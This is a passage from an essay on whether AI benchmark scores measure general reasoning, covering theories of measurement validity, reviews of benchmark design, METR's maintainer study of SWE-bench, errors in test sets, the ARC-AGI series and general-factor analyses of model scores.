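Operationalism is the view that a concept means nothing more than the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman accepted that, on this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light pulses were strictly speaking two concepts. The best-known statement of this kind in psychology is Boring's 1923 claim, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, that "intelligence is what the tests test". If so, tests would have no hidden quantity to miss, and the circularity between defining intelligence and measuring it would disappear.

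Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) point out in *Validity and Truth* that if a construct is just the expected score on a test, every test measures its own construct perfectly, and two different tests measure two different things. On this definition, nobody could call a benchmark a bad test of reasoning, and a laboratory would contradict itself if it said that a model's score had risen while its reasoning got worse. The definition removes the worry only by replacing the ability in question with a score. Whatever anyone calls that ability, customers have lost something if the model now misreads contracts that it used to read correctly.

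Boring offered his definition only as a starting point, to be widened as psychologists learned how test scores related to other achievements. He knew of competent army surgeons who had scored low, and he attributed their competence to special abilities that were not intelligence. He may have been right about the surgeons, but someone could use the same argument to dismiss any ability that a test leaves out.

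Realists hold that a mental attribute exists whether or not anyone tests for it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, call a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because heating makes mercury expand. A benchmark would be valid for reasoning ability if better reasoning caused higher scores. Realism explains how a score can be wrong, since it can also rise for some other reason, such as a leaked answer sheet. It also explains why different instruments often agree, since they may all be responding to the same attribute.

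It is hard to show that the attribute exists and to explain how it produces the answers. With temperature, a good account of this came only at the end. *Primacy of theory* (2024) contrasts the realist position with that of Borgstede and Eggert, who think that psychology's main problem is badly defined concepts, not unobservable ones. If they're right, realism can't get psychologists out of the circle, because applying the realist test would first require a worked-out theory. Borsboom himself now describes psychological attributes as "organizing principles".

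Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden acknowledge a further limit in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. An attribute that explains differences between people need not describe a process inside any one of them. Even if a single hidden ability explained why some language models outscore others, a model whose score rose after training would not necessarily have gained more of that ability.

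On the third view, "intelligence" or "reasoning" names a useful summary with no single cause behind it. A decathlete's points total, for instance, summarises her performance but doesn't cause it. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) explains how this could be true of intelligence. In its "mutualism" model, abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a book. Scores on different tests can then rise together without a common cause, and an IQ score is a weighted sum of them. Choosing between two such sums is a practical matter that depends mainly on which one predicts better.

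Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complains that psychologists add up the answers to a questionnaire and then treat the sum as the attribute itself. The sums will always rank people from low to high because numbers are ordered, even if the attribute is not.

The strongest objection to the summary view is that a summary covers only what went into it. If one ability causes success on ten tests, high scores on those ten are a reason to expect success on an eleventh that also depends on it. A decathlon total, by contrast, is much weaker evidence of how well an athlete swims. A defender of the summary view can reply that abilities which help each other grow will usually occur together, so the total still has some predictive value. That is plausible for children but less clear for a model whose developers choose which tasks to train, and premise 4 is about the abilities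 they leave out.

The worry makes sense under both realism and the summary view. A realist would mean that the underlying ability had declined. Someone who prefers the summary view would mean that performance had fallen across some wider set of tasks, and would then have to say which tasks and how much each counts.

### Where the comparison with temperature breaks

Water boils at the same temperature whichever thermometer people put in it. A cold thermometer cools a cup of tea slightly, but physicists can calculate the effect. Language models are different because developers train them to score higher on the tests. According to Boring, one of the basic facts about intelligence tests is that people who retake one can't change their scores very much, however hard they try. But a developer can often change a model's score a great deal by training it on similar questions.

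This weakens Regnault's test. Suppose two sets of algebra problems rank twenty models in almost the same order, which is some evidence that both sets measure the same ability. A developer then trains one model on thousands of problems written in the same style. Its scores on both sets rise, and the two sets still agree, but the model may be no better at any other kind of reasoning. Comparing instruments reveals only the errors they don't share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about physical measurements, which could all suffer from a common bias. Regnault had to worry about errors from his glass and his gases, but nobody was altering the bath to improve the thermometer's reading.

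Temperature also turned out to be one quantity. The liquids in the table give different values for how much hotter one bath is than another, but they nearly always give the same answer about which is hotter. The exception is water near freezing. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees, so a water thermometer gives about the same reading at 0 as at 8. The other liquids all give different readings at those two temperatures, so it's easy to see that the water thermometer is at fault. DeepSWE and FrontierCode rank GPT-5.5 and Claude in opposite orders, but this may be because they measure different abilities, not because either benchmark is faulty.

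Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, argued that an intelligence test is not like a ruler, because people had learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks, but had not isolated intelligence. Temperature also took work to isolate. In the 1760s Joseph Black realised that melting ice takes in heat without getting hotter, so the amount of heat and the temperature had to be different quantities. Reasoning might similarly separate into several abilities, each with its own good measure.

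General reasoning ability might also resemble poverty, which the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt class as a "Ballung" concept, one with fuzzy boundaries that vary with context. They think a single scale loses part of such a concept's meaning, and that people need several measures, chosen to suit their purposes.

### What is left of premise 2

General reasoning has no agreed definition, but that alone doesn't prevent measuring it. A laboratory could start with clear cases, such as pairs of arguments where experts agree which is better. It could keep the tests that rank those pairs as the experts do, drop any test whose alternative versions give conflicting results, and use the rest on harder cases. If a trusted test later gave a result that the experts disagreed with, the laboratory could investigate which was wrong.

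Premise 1 requires only that reasoning ability can be ordered from worse to better, as a thermoscope orders things from colder to hotter without giving degrees. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that other psychologists assume, without seriously checking, that mental attributes have the structure of quantities. That is a serious objection to saying that one model reasons twice as well as another, but Premise 1 doesn't require such a comparison.

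General reasoning ability has no clean measure, for reasons that have little to do with definitions. Developers train systems on the kinds of task that the tests contain, and nobody has shown that the many abilities people call reasoning can be measured on a single scale. A laboratory could reduce the first problem by keeping some tests out of training, and could deal with the second by reporting several scores, as Burnell and colleagues propose.

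An automated loop with a fixed test has no way to reject that test, whereas Regnault could look at his mercury thermometers and decide to stop using them.

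## When a test score is evidence of a general ability

A language model that answers 85 of 100 questions correctly on a science exam will probably do about as well on another exam with the same syllabus. A developer who announces that the model reasons like a graduate student is claiming much more. The score supports that claim only if success on the exam depends on reasoning and the exam covers a wide enough range of reasoning.

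### Kinds of validity

GPQA is an exam of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard even for someone with access to Google. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it presented GPQA as a test of graduate-level reasoning. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use GPQA to work out what evidence such a claim would need.

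The least demanding kind of validity is face validity. A test has it if it looks like a test of the ability it is meant to measure. GPQA looks like a test of reasoning because most people who try its questions have to think. But a model may be able to answer them from memory.

A test has content validity if its questions cover every important part of the ability it is meant to measure. GPQA's questions come from three sciences, and each question has one correct option. None requires the model to plan a project, work out what another person believes or notice that a question has no answer. GPQA therefore has fair content validity for graduate science but poor content validity for general reasoning.

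A test has convergent validity when its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct. If GPQA measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on logic puzzles and legal arguments. Salaudeen and colleagues reviewed the evidence in the original GPQA paper and found no comparison with other tests of reasoning.

Discriminant validity means that a test's scores agree less with tests of something different than with tests of the same thing. For a reasoning test, the usual alternative explanation of a high score is knowledge, since a chemist may work out how two compounds react or recall it. GPQA tried to deal with this by giving its questions to people from other fields, who did badly even with Google. That suggests a quick search isn't enough to answer them, but it doesn't rule out recall by a model that has read far more chemistry than anyone could search through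 in the time allowed.

A designer can also build a test on which two explanations of success predict different answers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving example sentences. The rules went against the usual patterns of real languages, so a model that only reproduced familiar word patterns should have drifted back towards ordinary language. Instead, the models' output tended to shift in the direction the rules required, and a few answers matched a complicated translation key exactly. The researchers take this as evidence of some abstraction but explicitly don't claim to have found general reasoning.

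Finally, a test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an independent standard or predict an outcome that people care about. For GPQA, the outcome might be how well a model diagnoses patients or designs experiments. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence on this in the original GPQA paper either. They treat criterion validity as separate from construct validity, while other researchers count all five kinds of validity as parts of the case for construct validity.

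The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that nobody validates a test, only "a principle for making inferences" from it. On this view, the same GPQA score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Borsboom and his colleagues disagree, arguing that validity depends on whether the attribute being tested causes the scores. A laboratory can use Cronbach and Meehl's advice without settling that dispute, by first writing down the claim and then checking how far it goes beyond what was tested.

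Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They consider it a small step to conclude that the system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, and a large one to conclude that it has reached an expert's level of mathematical reasoning. The small step may be larger than they suggest, because Olympiad problems are for school pupils and don't require university subjects such as linear algebra. But anyone can check that step quickly by giving the system questions from a textbook, whereas nobody can check the large one that way.

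### The objection to "general" benchmarks

In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark could be as general as researchers were claiming. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. One room is for carrots and another is for things found on a wall. When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

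Raji and colleagues were writing about benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated progress on these benchmarks as progress towards general visual or language understanding. But particular people had chosen the benchmarks' contents for particular purposes, from the material they had.

Benchmarks used to serve narrower purposes. By 1976 the United States government was running standard programs on rival computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to compete on shared data, with a referee to score the entries. A buyer who wants to process files can learn a lot from a file-processing benchmark. Raji and colleagues don't dispute this use, but they object to treating benchmark scores as evidence of general ability.

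A small benchmark could be evidence of general reasoning ability if its questions were a random sample of all reasoning tasks. A pollster can estimate how forty million people will vote by asking a thousand of them, provided she picks them at random from the electoral roll. A benchmark designer can't sample reasoning this way because there is no agreed list of reasoning tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, would classify planning as reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues would put it elsewhere. Adding more questions of the same type doesn't make the sample more representative.

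The wider reading of test scores, as evidence of general ability, has since been used in publicity as well as research. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how companies now establish what their models can do mainly through press releases and blog posts, using benchmarks they choose themselves.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

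Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how researchers design benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

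The experts filled in a questionnaire about what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its designers claimed. To check consistency, two experts independently reviewed 46 of the articles. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across the collection, 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So only about four in ten benchmarks came with a definition that researchers widely accept.

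Other weaknesses had little to do with definitions. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on the questions that were easiest to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because contestants can't use calculators, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles large numbers. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

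Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose version A of a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and version B answers 81. A gap of two often arises by chance, so the scores give little reason to prefer B. If an automated loop keeps every change that raises the score by two, it will keep many changes that had no effect on the model's ability.

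In the review, 53.4% of articles offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so benchmark design may have improved since.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative questions, disclose what they have reused and guard against questions turning up in training data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* summarises the other three, which are to report statistical uncertainty, analyse the models' errors and justify the benchmark as a measure of its subject.

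The definition recommended as a first step is modest. It has to state what the benchmark covers and what it leaves out, and it can be partly negative. For example, a designer who writes that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning hasn't explained what reasoning is, but she has a reason to write fresh questions. Starting with such a limited definition is consistent with the history of thermometers, since people built good ones long before they could define temperature.

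### Whether reasoning tests measure reasoning

The review examined what designers wrote about their benchmarks, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined the scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 tested safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models barely differed from the middling ones, and four on which models often lost marks for the format of their answers. According to TecnoAndroid, the study involved Stanford researchers and was due for presentation at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026.

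The method follows from convergent and discriminant validity. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers measured how closely their rankings of the models agreed. If the label "reasoning" means something, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark.

The capability benchmarks passed the first half of this check but mostly failed the second. Scores on the reasoning benchmarks tended to agree with one another, but they often agreed just as well with scores on the knowledge benchmarks. Only the summarisation benchmarks produced scores that differed from the rest.

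A second analysis used answers to individual questions. The researchers predicted answers they had set aside, giving each model either one ability score for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate score for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the prediction by 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. So treating reasoning and knowledge as different abilities helped no more than treating two kinds of reasoning that way.

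The label "reasoning" may be part of the problem. The reasoning group included school mathematics, puzzles from the American law school admission test, continuing everyday scenes sensibly, and judging whether two database records describe the same thing. Someone who thinks of reasoning as deduction would leave out at least the last of these.

The result also depends on which models were tested. The open models ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 685 billion, and large models tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged four to fourteen, the taller ones usually know more words, though height and vocabulary are different things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of overall ability. Their result means that we can't tell from these benchmarks, used on these models, whether a high scorer is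 better at reasoning in particular. Reasoning and knowledge might still vary independently among models of similar size.

They also report that, across reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the way a benchmark collects and scores answers predicted agreement between rankings better than its subject did. Refusal benchmarks test whether a system declines harmful requests. The finding's relevance to reasoning is doubtful. Nearly all the refusal benchmarks used a language model as the judge and none of the reasoning benchmarks did, so the effects of format and subject are hard to separate. The clearest evidence for an effect of format is a refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions, whose ranking resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests.

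Comparing rankings can also expose a mislabelled benchmark. BBQ is supposed to detect social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may have missed that the information isn't there. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than with those on the other bias benchmarks. According to TecnoAndroid, Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, objects that a biased model will pass if it spots the trick, while an unbiased model will fail if it doesn't.

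Some benchmarks did distinguish refusing harmful requests from refusing harmless ones. Researchers introduced over-refusal tests because a model that refused harmless requests could still do well on refusal tests. In the data, models that scored higher on refusal tests tended to score lower on over-refusal tests, where a high score means answering harmless requests. A laboratory that used only refusal tests would have missed this pattern.

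*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem within a single safety score, which can fall because the model is less safe, the request is harder, or the translation is bad.

### Test scores and maintainers' decisions

Agreement between benchmarks can't show that any of them predicts useful work. Checking that requires comparing scores with an outcome outside the benchmarks. In March 2026 METR made this comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it resolves the issue.

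METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge, or accept, into a project. Two came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, covering 95 of the 500 issues, and said whether they would merge each one. Of those changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

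Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, to measure how strict the maintainers were. They accepted only 68% of these changes. METR therefore divided the AI agents' merge rates by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would get a corrected rate of 50%.

After correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency, the merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average, compared with about 35 points before the correction. Even with the correction, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or failed to fix the reported problem.

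The correction isn't perfect. The human-written changes were already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have recognised some of them and been more lenient. In that case, the maintainers would be stricter than the 68% suggests, and the true gap would be smaller than 24 points. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they would normally run.

The agents used models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), all old by the standards of late 2026. METR says newer models might perform differently and doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems with style.

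The study is better evidence about the score than about the agents. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automatic tests on 61 and 63 of 95 issues, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models. A loop that selected models by their automatic score would have rated the two almost equally.

Whether a change is merged is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. An agent may reason well enough to fix a difficult bug and still have its change rejected because it named its variables badly. The rejections most relevant to reasoning are those of changes that didn't fix the problem.

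Premise 3 is that recognition is too slow, expensive or unreliable to replace a score. The maintainers' reviews are evidence both for and against this. The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, so their judgement was noisy. But they also caught faults in working code, and some outright failures, that the automatic tests had missed.

### Errors in the tests

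A score can mislead because the test contains mistakes. Desai and colleagues found 52 questions in bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, that tell the model to answer with a single word but require a two-step route such as "west north". Of the 53 models they tested, 47 got all 52 questions wrong.

SWE-bench Verified has similar faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so a pass on these problems may be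 better evidence of memorisation than of skill.

METR found far fewer wrongful rejections than OpenAI did. Its maintainers looked at changes that had failed the automatic tests on 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one issue. Both results can be right, because OpenAI counted tests that would reject some correct solution and looked only at problems that models often failed. METR counted correct solutions that an agent had written and the tests had rejected.

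The research institute Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, and issued a corrected version in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The hardest tier now has 43 problems, so one wrong answer key changes a score by more than two percentage points.

Designers can find many such errors without rereading every question. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, reports that up to 84% of the questions flagged by statistics of this kind had real faults. Until someone corrects these faults, a system selected on the score gains nothing by reasoning correctly on those questions and may gain by learning the mistakes.

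### A test built from a definition

Most benchmark designers collect tasks first and then decide what to call the ability. Chollet first defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, then designed his ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test that definition.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each enclosed shape with yellow, or to slide every object down until it hits something. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong square counts as failure. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising one helps little with the next. Success is also less likely to come from knowledge than it is on GPQA, because the puzzles require so little of it.

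ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. A puzzle may combine several rules or make one depend on another. For example, the colour of a border may determine what happens to the shapes inside it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded and that now runs the tests, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system that presses buttons until something works scores low. The score reflects how efficiently the system learns each game, so it is closer to Chollet's definition than a score on a single puzzle.

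| Test | People | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% on average | Under 3% (o3, 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Solve every game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The three human figures aren't directly comparable. The 64% comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris and colleagues, 2024), which gave ordinary people the harder of the two public sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and allowed three attempts at each. The 60% is the average score of the people who tried ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reports only that people can solve all the games, which doesn't mean any one person solved them all.

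OpenAI's o3 produced the first high score on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, a preview version scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called it a breakthrough, but disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. By his definition of intelligence, this training makes the score less impressive.

Results on ARC-AGI-2 then helped show what the earlier scores meant. At its medium setting, the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 53% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but under 3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. People's average scores on the two tests were much closer together. So what o3 had learned from the first test's puzzles was not the ability that lets people solve both.

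That comparison is a little unfair to o3, because ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to be easy for people and hard for the AI systems of the time. Someone could also collect puzzles that are easy for machines and hard for people. A low score on a test made this way shows that a gap exists, but not how much of reasoning it covers.

AI systems took about five years to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-1, less than one on ARC-AGI-2 and under six months on ARC-AGI-3. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general, or developers may now target each new version as soon as it appears. ARC Prize keeps the scored puzzles secret, but developers can still train models on similar ones, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

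### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 results for it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives 62.7% with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI designed. Claude Opus 5 had led in July with 30.2%.

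Context management means deciding what information a model keeps available during a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a game may last for hundreds of moves, so the early moves have to be dropped or summarised. A poor summary might leave out the discovery that the red button opens the door. The model would then have to learn this again, which takes extra actions and so lowers its score.

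OpenAI says Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. They don't dispute either score, but they disagree over whether to credit the result to Astra alone or to Astra with the software around it. The Next Web took a side in the title of its article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

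There are good reasons to accept OpenAI's reading. The product that customers use includes a harness. People also keep notes during long tasks, and few would credit a scientist's reasoning to her notebook. Context management alone can't win a game, because something still has to work out the rules. Astra may always have been able to learn these games, and the Standard harness may have made it forget what it had learned.

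ARC Prize's choice is better for comparing models. If Astra uses its maker's software and a rival uses a generic harness, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the model. The harness may also reflect the ability of its engineers, who decided what was worth remembering. On Chollet's definition, their decisions are part of the system's prior knowledge. The harness's features would be weaker evidence of general ability if someone had tuned them to ARC-AGI-3 than if they worked equally well for a week of bookkeeping.

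Two experiments would narrow the disagreement. Running other companies' models with comparable context management would show how much the software adds to any strong model. Running Astra with the same features on long tasks unlike games would show whether the gain extends beyond the test.

Even the 99.9% covers only part of reasoning. It is strong evidence that Astra, with that harness, can learn small unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, which no system could do in March. The games have definite rules and a way to win, and the player can test an idea by trying it. A judge weighing two conflicting witnesses has no such feedback, and neither does a doctor deciding whether the evidence is too thin for a diagnosis. To find out whether Astra can do those things, a laboratory needs other tests, or other grounds for thinking that systems which learn games well also reason well in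 such cases.

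## Whether test scores reveal one ability or many

A laboratory can't test every kind of reasoning, so it has to judge some of a model's abilities from its results on tests of others. That works if reasoning abilities rise and fall together, and some people reject premise 4 because they think these abilities do. Plenty of data supports this view, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. But more than one explanation fits the data, and some of these explanations give no assurance about untested abilities.

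### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together exactly, 0 means that a high score on one test is no guide to the other, and a negative number means that people who do better on one tend to do worse on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

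Spearman proposed that one underlying quantity, general intelligence or g, explained the pattern. The general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests (40 to 50% in people). Krakauer (2026) adds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that independently built sets of tests give general factors that correlate above 0.95. The factor also helps predict educational attainment and job performance.

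Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is a pattern in the scores, which anyone can calculate from a table of results. Psychological g is a single capacity inside each person that causes the pattern. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen as the speed or efficiency of the brain. The pattern is well established, but psychologists still disagree about whether a single capacity causes it.

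Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could make their scores correlate even without a general ability. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small, independent processes, and each test draws on 80 of them, picked at random. Two tests then share 64 processes on average. If every process counts equally, the scores correlate at 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8. Mutualism, in which developing one ability helps develop others, could also produce such correlations without a common cause.

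If Thomson is right, a system selected on its scores gets better at an untested task only when that task uses the processes that improved.

### Calculating the factor

Principal component analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The researcher rescales every column to have a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Five tests then have a total variance of 5. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

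Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.82, which is the average that Krakauer found among eight benchmarks for language models. The tests are interchangeable, so each gets the same weight, 1/√5. The variance of the weighted sum is

(5 + 20 × 0.82) ÷ 5 = 1 + 4 × 0.82 = 4.28

The 5 in brackets is the total variance of the five tests, and the 20 counts the pairs of different tests, each in both orders. The figure 4.28 is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. It means that a single number for each model captures 86% of the total variance in scores. Four smaller components account for the remaining 0.72, at 0.18 each.

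Latent factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from:

score = loading × ability + error

Each test has its own loading, which is how strongly the ability affects it, and its own error term, which covers whatever affects that test alone, such as an odd answer format. In the example, every loading is √0.82, or about 0.91, so the ability accounts for 82% of the variance. Principal component analysis has no error term, so its first component also includes a little of the variance specific to each test, which raises the figure to 86%.

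When there are several factors, some researchers report each one's share of the communal variance, the part of the total variance that all the factors explain together. These percentages are higher than the factors' shares of the total variance. If there is only one factor, its share of the communal variance is 100% regardless of the data.

A researcher also needs a rule for how many dimensions to keep. A common one, parallel analysis, keeps only those with larger eigenvalues than random tables of the same shape usually produce. The choice of rule, models and tests can greatly change the answer. Zhu (2026) mentions two earlier studies in *One Capability or Many?*, one that found three factors among 29 language models and another that found eight among 60.

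Neither method can explain why the tests correlate. For five tests built from Thomson's 100 processes, the first component would account for about 84% of the variance.

### The same pattern in language models

Ilić and Gignac took results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so they removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names and sizes, until 591 were left. They used 12 tests meant to cover four abilities: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Zhu gives the average correlation in this study as 0.73, and Krakauer gives the general factor's share of the variance as about 66%. The analysis did not separate the four abilities as planned. Apart from the general factor, it found only a combined factor for knowledge and reading.

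Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. A student who has studied the whole syllabus also does well in every exam, so correlations between students' exam scores could reflect hours of study as well as intelligence.

Later studies found an even larger first dimension.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
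| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The studies are also not fully independent, because Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Zhu's 96 entries include some models several times, at different settings for how long they may work on a question.

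Close agreement between models' scores on different benchmarks could mean that the models have a single general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* instead treats the agreement as a limitation of current evaluation, in which many benchmarks measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic and distinct mental tasks. If the benchmarks do measure the same thing, their agreement doesn't show how the models would perform on tests of other abilities.

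Zhu's results also show that a single factor can leave out useful information. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and four benchmarks based on paid professional work or multi-step tasks did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors predicted slightly better than one. Three factors did better with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

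### Epoch's index and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks from a set in which every pair shared at least five models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicted its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicted its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. One of its measures covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one.

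Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from models that have taken more than one. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 30% on a new one. The new test is evidently harder, so a second model that scores 60% on it will rank above the first, even without taking the old test. This lets Epoch follow progress after models saturate the older benchmarks.

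*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that representing each model with one number is an assumption, and that the number can't fully describe what a model can do. Like an average over domains, the index can hide a loss in one ability behind a gain in another. The scores that METR examined at Anthropic came from an index of this kind.

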